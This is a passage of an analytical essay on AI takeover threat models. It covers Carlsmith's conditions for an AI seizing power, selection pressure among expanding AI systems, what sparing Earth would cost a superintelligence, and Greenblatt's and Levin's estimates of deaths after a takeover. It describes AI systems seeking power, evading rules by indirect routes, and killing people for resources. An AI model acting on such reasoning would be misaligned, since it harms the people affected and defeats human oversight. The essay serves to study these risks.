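The guarantee weakens as the task gets harder. If only one human plan in a billion would succeed, $q$ has to be about a billionth, and a disastrous plan can become up to a billion times more likely. The guarantee also weakens over a long series of choices. A system that picks each of 20 steps from the better half of ordinary options can produce a sequence about a million times more likely than it would have been for a person, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The ordinary behaviour also has to be safe. Companies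 clear forests every day, so a quantilizer based on what companies do might clear them too. Nobody has yet worked out how to train a quantilizer in practice.

Other researchers want to design AI systems that don't maximise anything. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* criticises the assumption that there is some objective function that would make an AI behave morally if maximised. The project looks for designs without a utility function. If several plans are good enough, designers could have the system choose between them by explicit safety criteria, which seems better than leaving the choice to chance. But they would have to specify those criteria, and a system that misunderstood them could pass every check and still do harm.

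### Whether the aims of AI workers would conflict with ours

People could survive alongside AI that has no admirable values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that it would be enough for very powerful systems to have no interest in destroying humanity, perhaps because they care only about obscure mathematics or want to explore space. They call this "AI indifference". An AI that gave people no weight but wanted the Earth's steel wouldn't count as indifferent in this sense, because it would have an instrumental reason to harm us.

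Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we will get such systems, partly because a company that employs AI workers will want them to promote its success over long periods, often at the expense of its rivals. They expect these workers to come into serious conflict with humans, because the workers would serve some people against others. Rory Svarc objects in a published reply, *Defending Alignment*, that governments also make long-term plans and favour their own citizens, but that this alone doesn't give us much reason to think they will destroy humanity. Somebody who expects destruction has to explain how the conflict would lead to it.

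Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they sympathise with this point, but that countries keep the peace partly by deterrence. Each fears the damage the others could do, and people may have no way to deter an AI far more powerful than they are. Cappelen and his colleagues add that they are considering the next few thousand years, over which countries might well cause a catastrophe too. The point about deterrence is convincing for an AI that people can't threaten. But a lack of deterrence only removes a reason for restraint, and a machine whose goal is met by 1,000 clips doesn't need to be deterred.

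Cappelen and colleagues also appeal to instrumental convergence and expect AI systems to compete with people for scarce resources and for control. Svarc replies, much as Thorstad does, that the convergence thesis leaves open how much power an agent will seek, or what it will give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he always does best by pursuing more. Svarc thinks more capable agents may also have more varied goals, which could include deferring to people and avoiding violence.

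Cappelen and colleagues concede that researchers are still investigating how strong the convergence argument is. They suggest strengthening it with assumptions about how people will treat AI systems. If companies constantly delete AIs, replace them with newer ones and frustrate most of their goals, an AI's desire to survive would be more likely to end in catastrophe. The danger would then depend partly on human policy. This brings the argument closer to Shulman's, since an AI that does badly under cooperation has less to lose by attacking.

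Their remaining argument about goals is that developers wouldn't settle for a harmless AI that ignored us. If a laboratory built very intelligent systems that immediately left the Earth without hurting anyone, it would go back to work and try to build ones it could use. Svarc grants this, but replies that developers have an even stronger incentive to avoid AI that wants to destroy us. Both are right about the incentives. A useful AI has to care about something its customers care about, which could be as limited as a tidy set of accounts. This doesn't settle whether competition would favour systems whose goals require more resources.

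### Which of these goals training is likely to produce

In a later essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI would have to meet before it sought power in a dangerous way, and groups them under agency, motivation and incentives. Agency requires the AI to plan, act consistently on its plans, and consider plans to seize power. Its motivations must include a concern for outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain and use power. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into extra computers, even if they would help.

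The incentives depend on how the AI compares its best attempt at seizing power with its best alternative. We can put Carlsmith's factors into a rough inequality. The AI makes the attempt if

$$p\,(A - I) + (1-p)\,F > S$$

where $p$ is its chance of success and $A$ is how much it values the power it would win. $I$ is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, $F$ is the value it puts on a failed attempt, and $S$ is how satisfied it would be without trying. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with a 50% chance of failing or getting caught. She may refuse because she likes her job, because she thinks stealing is wrong, because she fears prison, or because money means little to her if she has to spend the rest of her life on the run.

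The properties of a goal that could lead an AI to spare the hospital affect different terms. Satiation raises $S$ and leaves little for $A$ to add, heavy discounting lowers $A$ if the reward comes late, and rules about conduct raise $I$. Several modest influences may together be enough to protect the hospital. Carlsmith compares this with how societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

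But these protections depend heavily on the difficulty of seizing power. Few people try to become billionaires, as Gallow noted, but Carlsmith says in his earlier report that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If an AI could take over the world with ease, $p$ would be close to 1 and the consequences of failure would hardly matter. It would also have so many routes that it could probably find one its rules didn't forbid. For example, a rule against taking steel without consent wouldn't stop the purchasing system from buying the hospital and closing it. Even a slight preference for having the world would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over this easily, though other AIs nearly as capable might prevent it.

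Carlsmith expects developers, by default, to build AI that plans and is concerned with outcomes, because companies want AI that can run experiments or manage a business. He is less sure how far into the future that concern will extend. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, and many useful tasks are short. Others take years, such as helping a company grow or looking after somebody's retirement savings.

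Training may also produce a system with a longer horizon than its developer intended. A developer who trains a system to be harmless might get one that tries to minimise harm in the distant future, which could give it a use for a great deal of power. As Carlsmith explains in his earlier report, training selects systems that perform well, and they can do so for the wrong reason. The system that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests is an example. A system that learned to fill orders for 1,000 clips might have learned to want 1,000 clips, the customer's approval, or as many clips as its supervisors would allow.

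Deliberate attempts to build in restraint face the same difficulty. Developers could reward systems for avoiding large side effects, obeying the law or having little use for extra resources, but they would again be selecting for behaviour and hoping for the right motive. Carlsmith thinks short time horizons may be easier to produce and check than most properties because they are so coarse. *Risk-Averse AIs* is cautiously optimistic about diminishing returns for a similar reason, since the target is broad and easy to reward accurately.

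Nobody yet knows whether restraint that developers train into a system on small tasks would last once the system could take far more at little risk. Researchers can measure how language models behave on bounded tasks, but those models have had little chance to take enough resources to threaten anyone. Carlsmith considers it unclear whether even superintelligent agents would by default have an overall incentive to seize power. The answer depends partly on their satisfaction, scruples and fear of failure, none of which developers can yet reliably detect by examining a network's internals.

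## Conversion driven by competition instead of by preference

Even if developers build most AI systems to stop when the job is done, those systems could end up with a tiny share of all resources if a few others keep expanding, because the others gather more and put more of it into further growth. Conversion could happen this way without any system judging that matter has a better use.

Imagine a hundred equal paperclip factories run by AI, each earning a surplus of 2% per period. Ninety-nine of them spend half the surplus on the local hospital and reinvest the rest, so they grow by 1%. One reinvests everything and grows by 2%. After $t$ periods, the ratio of the fast factory's resources $F$ to the combined resources $S$ of the slow ones is

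$$\frac{F_t}{S_t} = \frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1.02}{1.01}\right)^t$$

The two sides are level when this equals 1, at $t = \ln 99 / \ln(1.02/1.01)$, or about 466 periods.

| Period | Slow factories | Fast factory and its offshoots | Fast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 233 | 1,006 | 101 | 9% |
| 466 | 10,200 | 10,200 | 50% |
| 932 | 1.05 million | 104 million | 99% |

The calculation uses growth rates and doesn't include preferences. The fast factory might have the goal of making paperclips, or it might be following an old instruction that nobody cancelled. It doesn't need to rank states of the whole world, so the argument also applies to systems that aren't optimisers.

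The slow factories still grow while their share shrinks. By period 466 they have about a hundred times what they started with, and the hospital is better funded than ever. The trouble starts when free resources run out. If the total supply is 10,000 times the initial stock, the factories exhaust it around period 692, when the fast ones hold nine-tenths of it. After that, a factory can grow only by taking matter that someone else is using, such as the steel in the hospital's frame.

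### What the arithmetic needs

The result depends on three conditions. The factories must reinvest different fractions, because otherwise no share would change. New factories must inherit the policy of the factory that built them, because otherwise those built by the fast factory would grow no faster than the rest. And there must be no authority that can restrain growth. A government that took half of the fast factory's surplus would keep that factory's share at 1% forever.

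The difference in growth rates also has to last. If the fast factory's returns fell as it got bigger, it might never catch up. A lead of one percentage point for 466 periods is a lot to assume about a real industry, though the periods could be short for software that copies itself.

### From organisms to star systems

The biophysicist Alfred Lotka applied similar reasoning to living things in 1922. His *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* starts from Ludwig Boltzmann's observation that organisms compete above all for available energy. Lotka inferred that the organisms best at capturing energy and directing it towards the survival of their species have the advantage. P2P Foundation's *Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* quotes his "law of evolution", that the total flow of energy through the system tends towards "a maximum compatible with the constraints".

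Some later writers treated Lotka's principle as a law of physics, which would make conversion look almost inevitable. *What did Lotka really say?*, a critical reassessment, finds that the principle follows from more general entropy principles only under rather stringent extra conditions. Growth can also be limited by something other than energy. A cactus in strong sunshine grows slowly because it is short of water, so catching more light wouldn't help it much.

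Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, took the argument into space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonisation in which "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies act independently, and that an empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are the ones whose strategy moves fastest, whatever the founders wanted. If $x$ is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, $T$ is the time between them, and $G$ is the number of surviving successors per colony, the winning strategy solves

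$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \geq 1$$

If one seed in ten survives the journey, a colony that launches ten seeds after five years just replaces itself. A colony that stays a hundred years and launches a thousand seeds leaves a hundred successors, but by then other colonists have moved on ahead of it.

Competition can therefore leave resources unused. Hanson's colonists are in such a hurry that they leave large amounts behind, and he suggests that a region like ours could be one they passed through. Competition rewards saving whatever is scarce, which at his frontier is time. On a crowded planet, electricity or land might be scarce instead, and then the systems that left the least unused would do best.

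### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known version of the argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. Hendrycks expects companies to adapt AI agents to their own purposes, and some to be lax about it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often earn more, and other companies will copy it.

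Hendrycks thinks a tendency to seek power could spread in the same way, because an agent with more resources does more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it. He calls the resulting systems selfish, referring to their behaviour and not their intentions. A lion that kills a rival's cubs has more offspring as a result, without intending to spread its genes.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer because people preferred it, and nobody lost food or water as a result. While people decide what gets copied, a system can spread by being useful, cheap or honest. Hendrycks's argument therefore also requires people to lose that control. He expects competition to cause this, as companies drop human checks that slow them down. He says the pressure will be stronger if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face intense economic or military rivalry.

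Biologists and philosophers disagree about how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment and people gradually lose control. *The Selfish Machine*, which compares AI development to domestication, argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Its co-author Maarten Boudry replied to Müller and his colleagues that they overstate how close the danger is.

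*Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. The principle supports taking precautions, but it isn't evidence that the ecosystem scenario is near. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains the researchers' better argument, which is against the comparison with domestication. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect how well farmers could control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could make it harder to control.

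Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether selection can change AI agents that are unaware of it. They put 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a market and asked them an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's.

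Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the second, it fell from 37% to 10%, while the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The surviving prompts there included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The agents were never told the payment rule, had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming. In a control group without payments, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change wasn't statistically significant, but part of the improvement in the first market may have come from the rewriting.

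The experiment shows that selection can produce behaviour that no agent is aiming for, but not that selection favours acquiring resources. The agents had no way to take anything from anyone, and the second market favoured agents that used less, because using more cost them money. The researchers also decided who would be replaced and by what, which is closer to a breeder scenario than to an ecosystem.

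Competition can even favour AI that helps people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages that can spend resources on helping people or put everything into their own replication. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But a lineage's copies share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all, and people can choose which systems to repair. If people mostly repair the helpful ones, helping insures a lineage against such failures, and selection favours some helping.

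Lo and Zhao find that this protection disappears if AI systems become good enough at repairing themselves. It also disappears if people stop checking which systems were helpful, because everyone benefits from the checking but few want to contribute to it. Selection may also produce too little help. In one set of simulations, people needed 32% of AI activity to be helpful to survive as AI became more abundant. Selection reached that level in time in 52% of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures occurred. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people, so their model doesn't test whether it would.

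### The case for staying compact

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who co-edited the book containing Yudkowsky's chapter, argued against expansion in *Against the Empire* (2008). He compares an "empire-state", which spreads across the stars without limit, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and keeps improving its use of what is there. He attributes life's often-cited tendency to fill every niche to natural selection, which is also how LeCun and Zador explained the survival instinct. He doesn't expect minds that run on computers to keep that tendency.

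Ćirković also thinks compactness has practical advantages. A civilisation spread over light years has to wait years for messages from its outposts. A compact one may not need distant stars for energy. Fusion in a star converts less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and he estimates that the gravity of the remnant holds at least ten times as much. He adds that astronomers have seen no galactic empires, and that colonial expansion has been the exception in human history, with countless city-states and no more than two dozen empires.

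Ćirković argues persuasively that not every advanced society would want to expand. But the selection argument doesn't require most societies to want expansion, and 99 of our hundred factories were restrained. He calls history his weakest evidence, and people can read it both ways. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that the rapidly expanding civilisations on Earth in effect won. Both readings could be correct, because Ćirković counts societies and the 2011 paper is about which ones prevailed.

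### Whether one expanding lineage is enough

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) object that predictions of restraint assume "a uniformity of motive". Every group able to expand would have to decide against it, or someone would have to stop those that didn't. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy, so a small group with unusual aims might be able to launch them. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) concludes that even if most civilisations abstain, the others will eventually control essentially all of the universe's resources.

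If the fast factory starts with a millionth of the total instead of a hundredth, it catches up after about 1,400 periods, which is only three times as long. Making expansion rare therefore delays the outcome but doesn't prevent it.

Preventing competitive conversion requires someone with the power to stop those who would do it anyway. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a dominant group could send "police probes" everywhere to block unauthorised expansion. The probes could stay unobtrusive and leave nearly all the matter they guarded untouched, so even a civilisation that spread across the universe wouldn't have to convert it. Selection would also have little time to change the original aims, because there would be so few steps between the first launch and the last star. *Space races* contrasts this with Hanson's model, in which short hops produce many generations.

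Hanson (2008) accepts in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that whether our descendants exploit or preserve their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Hendrycks proposes that AI systems and people could form a "Leviathan", an alliance that stops any single system from taking too much power. He warns that the alliance would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if its AI members colluded against people.

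Any such authority would find it easier to act early. At period 233, halfway to drawing level with the rest, the fast factory and its offshoots hold only 9% of the total. The rest could restrain them fairly easily then, but might not see the need. By period 932, the rest would be trying to restrain something 99 times their size. An agreement would also have to cover everyone able to build an expanding system, since a country that limited its own factories would only leave more resources for the others.

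A dominant AI could end the competition too, but what happened to the hospital would then depend on that AI's goal. If the goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, people would die even without competition.

### What competition does to the charge of human-centredness

According to the argument from selection, systems that turn fields into factories will become more common than systems that don't. This prediction could come true even if no person or machine believed that a wheat field was a poor use of land, and even if the machines didn't share human greed or any other human value.

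The argument depends on an empirical claim about competition instead of a shared value, and that claim could be wrong. We can investigate whether AI systems inherit a tendency to expand, whether expansion gives them an advantage, and who decides which systems get copied. Critics can still suspect that the picture of unrestrained rivalry comes from human markets and empires, as Chiang did when he compared superintelligent AI to growth-seeking companies. Rivalry could also harm people without generations of selection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that AIs at war with one another might seize human resources.

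For now, companies decide which models to train, and customers decide which ones to pay for. The selection argument would apply much more directly to AI systems that earned their own money, rented their own computers and made their own copies.

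## What an AI would gain from Earth and what sparing it would cost

Whether an AI expands by choice or because its rivals force it to, people's survival may depend on how much it would gain from using the resources they need and how much it would give up by leaving them alone. We can estimate both. Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that Earth is a tiny part of what a very powerful AI could eventually use, but they disagree about whether that protects people.

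### Half a billionth of the sunlight

Picture a sphere centred on the Sun and just large enough to reach Earth. All the Sun's light passes through it, and Earth blocks a small disc. If $R$ is Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, then, with the measurements that Iowa State University lists, Earth's share of the light is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{6.371 \times 10^6 \text{ m}}{2 \times 1.495 \times 10^{11} \text{ m}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

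The Sun radiates $3.83 \times 10^{26}$ watts, according to NASA's *Sun Lithograph* (2009), of which Earth intercepts about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts. That is about 9,000 times the power people use from all sources. Averaged over the planet's surface, it is 340 watts per square metre, the figure given in Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy* (2025).

A very advanced AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, it would lose a little under half a billionth of the energy it could otherwise collect.

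Earth matters more as a source of material. Its mass is only about 1/330,000 of the Sun's, but roughly half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that needed rock and metal, and couldn't yet extract them from the Sun, would give up much more by sparing the planet than by leaving it its sunlight.

### The energy in a forest

Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, according to *The Woody Planet*, and nearly all of them grow on land. Their dry weight is about twice that, using the conversion factor in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*. Spread evenly, this would put six kilograms of dry plant matter on every square metre of land. Dry wood releases about 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so each square metre holds roughly $10^8$ joules. Sunlight delivers the same amount in

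$$\frac{10^8 \text{ J/m}^2}{340 \text{ W/m}^2} \approx 290{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 3.4 \text{ days}$$

The figure of 340 watts is for the top of the atmosphere. Only a little over half of that light reaches the ground, where the same energy takes about six days to arrive. Soares once estimated ten days, which is the right order of magnitude, though he warned that he was relying on memory and hadn't done the calculation for years.

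All the biomass on land holds about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ joules, which the Sun emits in about 40 microseconds. The fat and protein in all human bodies hold about as much energy as the Sun emits in 0.01 microseconds.

To an AI that had only as much energy as humanity uses today, the same biomass would be worth far more, because it equals about 25 years of our consumption. But even this AI might value the land more than the trees. If it cleared the forest for solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity, they would produce $10^8$ joules per square metre in about a month, roughly what burning the forest would yield, and they would keep producing power for decades.

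### Soares's test

In 2023 Soares argued that a truly indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere, along with the Sun and the asteroids, if the biosphere held more energy than the AI would use to take it. Forests easily meet this condition, since loggers use much less energy to fell and haul a tree than the wood contains. Soares added that even a small gain in energy could help the AI launch its probes sooner and reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

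Soares also gave two reasons that don't depend on biomass: enclosing the Sun would freeze the Earth, and people might build a rival superintelligence. He thought it would probably be easier for the AI to take people apart than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever they built next.

His point about rivals is strongest while the AI is still weak. Shulman replied that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human without using many resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Even if guarding each of eight billion people took 100 times that much power, the total would be about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

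Soares meant his argument to cover only an AI that is indifferent to people, and he added a note clarifying this after critics objected that an AI might care about them a little. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny amount, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano agreed that a truly indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, but thought Soares had missed the most important question, which was how much more an AI could get by killing everyone. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's total resources. If an AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a very slight preference for or against their survival would matter more than those resources.

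Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that to protect the environment, respect other people's gods and avoid the deaths of strangers they hardly think about. An AI with similarly messy preferences might easily prefer that people survive.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems, which might have to grow fast or seize human resources to win. A weak AI might also kill many people during its takeover, for example by carrying out threats. Other AIs might be impatient, want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or dislike people. He thought an AI might also kill us for our resources because it didn't care about us at all, but he considered this less likely.

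He also thought that the by-products of rapid industry were a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Some arithmetic supports him. People use about 19 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose AI-run industry started at that level, using fusion power, and doubled its energy use every month. After about 13 months it would release as much heat as the Earth now absorbs from the Sun. A planet's temperature in kelvin rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed. Doubling that heat would therefore make the Earth about 19% hotter, and this rise of more than 50 degrees Celsius would kill nearly everyone, even if the industry took nothing from them.

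### Why sparing the Earth mostly costs time

Early on, an AI would have strong reasons to use the Earth, because all the factories, mines and power lines are here. It would have to build rockets and mining machines on Earth before it could use the plentiful metal in asteroids. An AI that protected the Earth would have to expand more slowly at first, or move its industry to the Moon or Mercury sooner.

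This restraint only delays the AI. If the AI's industry doubles every month and it pauses for a month, everything it does afterwards happens a month later. It still gets the asteroids and the Sun, and loses only what disappears in the meantime, such as uncollected starlight and galaxies that move out of reach.

We can estimate this loss by assuming that an AI's reachable resources shrink by one part in five billion a year. That is a rough figure for the effect of cosmic expansion, and the Sun also has about five billion years of fuel left. We also assume that four billion galaxies are within reach, each with 100 billion stars.

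| Delay | Share of resources lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 220 million |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 6.7 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 80 billion |
| Three years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 240 billion |

Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to delays of five years to two days. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year.

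Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause to move people into them, then resume. He thinks this would probably take less than a month, while preserving the Earth by doing more of the growth in space would probably take less than a year and almost certainly less than three. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might therefore choose the shelters and let the oceans boil.

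An impatient AI would lose much more from a delay than a patient one. If it valued each year's output 90% as much as the previous year's, waiting a month would lose it almost 1% of everything it valued, about 500 million times what a patient AI would lose. A slight concern for people might not outweigh that loss.

An AI racing a rival also loses a lot by delaying. Suppose two AIs start at the same size, both double in size every month, and will divide the solar system in proportion to their size when they meet. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will be half the size of its rival and get a third of the solar system instead of half, even though the two together lose almost nothing. This is why Christiano thinks war between AIs is so dangerous, even though the Earth is worth very little to AI systems as a whole. If the two AIs could agree to pause together, neither would fall behind.

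### The billionaire and the $77

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by comparing the Sun's light to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77.18 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send you that much just because he would hardly miss it.

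Yudkowsky argued only that being rich doesn't give someone a reason to spend money on another person's goal. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible ways to spend $77. If an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because all human bodies together run on 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

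Several readers of the essay thought Arnault was a bad example. He has given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to predict that a man that rich would spare a little for the less fortunate. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out in reply that billionaires give to causes they choose, which needn't include you. Arnault's donations show that a rich agent with some generosity can act on it, but they don't show that an AI would be generous.

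Another reader objected that people wouldn't be asking the AI for a gift, only to keep what they already have. Most people would refuse to give a stranger $77, but they also wouldn't kill him to take $77 from him. An indifferent optimiser doesn't distinguish between withholding a gift and taking what someone has, because it ranks only outcomes, regardless of whose sunlight it was. The idea that sunlight belongs to the people it falls on is therefore human-centred, and it would protect us if an AI shared it.

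Someone in the same discussion argued that Arnault refuses partly because he can't give $77 to everyone, whereas an AI would need to spare only one Earth. The writer Gwern Branwen replied with a parody in which a future AI explains that all its predecessors want an Earth too, and asks why humans have a better claim than they do. This fairly challenges the assumption that people would be the obvious recipients of an AI's charity. But an AI trained on human writing might well care especially about people, even if an impartial one wouldn't.

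### When trade protects the weaker party

Working for the AI might not keep people safe. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, both sides gain from trade, but only compared with living alone on their own resources. A comment on *Comparative advantage and AI* (2025) points out that the theorem assumes both traders have the option of being left alone, so it doesn't rule out MIRI's worry that the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one.

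Suppose the paperclip machine can make 100 clips or 50 crates an hour, and a nearby village can make two clips or four crates. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two clips for each crate it makes, while the village gives up only half a clip. If they trade one clip for each crate, the village can sell four crates an hour for four clips, twice as many clips as it could have made. The machine gives up four clips for those crates instead of the eight it would have given up to make them itself, so it gains four clips an hour.

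The village also stands on a field. If the machine covered that field with solar panels, it could make 50 more clips an hour. Trading with the villagers would gain it only six clips an hour, even at the lowest rate they could accept, half a clip per crate, so it does better by taking the field. If clearing the village uses resources that could have made 1,000 clips, the machine makes up the loss within a day.

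The villagers could lose the field without any violence. If they rented it, the machine could outbid them, because it would pay at most eight clips an hour for their crates and the field is worth 50 to it. The economist Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage will preserve human jobs, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that he concedes full employment could break down if people and AIs compete for something scarce, such as energy. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no law of economics keeps wages above what a person needs to live.

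*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people won't become redundant as horses did when cars replaced them, partly because people will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things other people make. It concedes that having work doesn't guarantee earning enough to eat. The argument depends mostly on ownership. If the villagers owned the field and the machine respected their ownership, they could charge it almost 50 clips an hour in rent and live much better than they had by selling crates. But an AI that had taken power against people's wishes would respect their property only if it had a reason to.

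Strong parties do sometimes trade with weak ones. European settlers and Native Americans traded extensively in furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts at one time accepted Native American shell beads as legal money. *Comparative advantage and AI* said that the two groups didn't trade much, but a reader corrected this. Despite the trade, the settlers took most of the land, so even long and profitable trade can fail to protect the weaker party.

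Another commenter used mosquitoes to argue that trade fails because the parties can't make agreements, not because one is much more powerful. People would gladly give mosquitoes stored animal blood if they stopped biting, and this might cost less than wiping them out. But mosquitoes can't understand the offer. People could understand an AI's offer, which is a reason for hope, particularly while fighting us would take a lot of resources. It is less reassuring over long periods, because the AI would have to kill people only once and could use their land and energy from then on. The comparison also leaves out that people don't need the space mosquitoes occupy.

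### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt has made the most detailed public estimate of deaths after an AI takeover, though he calls it low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, he expects that about half of the people alive would die and puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. His count of deaths includes people whose minds an AI copies into a computer against their wishes.

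Greenblatt considers it about 85% likely that a ruling AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing others, or never got round to acting on something it cared so little about. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, including for AIs that care a good deal more, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

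The rest of his estimate comes from killings during the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. Altogether, he expects about 35% of people to die in the cases without extinction, which gives

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on trade with parties other than us. An AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would offer something in return for their survival. It might also do so as part of an *acausal* bargain, in which agents who can't communicate each do what the other would want because they can predict each other's reasoning. When asked about the sources of an AI's small motive to spare people, he guessed that 60% came from such deals and 40% from the AI's own preferences. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI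 would care even a little, and only about 1% that it would care because of its training.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%.

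Levin expects that either few people would die or nearly everyone would, because people would fight back if an AI began boiling the oceans. They would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that an AI would calmly weigh people's lives against distant galaxies, because today's systems often misbehave by slipping into irrational or malicious personas.

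The argument about resistance is the most persuasive of these, and it exposes a weakness in Greenblatt's plan, since people might refuse to go into the shelters. But the figure of 89% is less far from Greenblatt's than it looks. It follows from Levin's other numbers if takeovers are only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, with about half dying in the middle group:

$$\frac{0.29 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.37} \approx 0.89$$

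If an AI could take over while killing almost nobody, as Greenblatt thinks it might, some of Levin's 63% would also count as takeovers, and the average would fall.

### Which slight preference an AI would have

As in Theorem 3, an AI spares people if it values their survival more than what it gives up by sparing them. A patient AI without rivals gives up so little that whether it spares them depends almost entirely on whether it values their survival at all. If it prefers them dead, it may kill them even when their resources are worth nothing to it.

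A slight concern for people may still not be enough to save them if it doesn't grow with the AI's wealth. One of Greenblatt's readers imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would give up to eight million stars to spare eight billion people. On the assumptions in the table, the AI loses about nine million stars for every hour it waits, so it would wait less than an hour to spare them. In reply to a similar objection, Greenblatt said he means a willingness to set aside some fraction of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He thinks this is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

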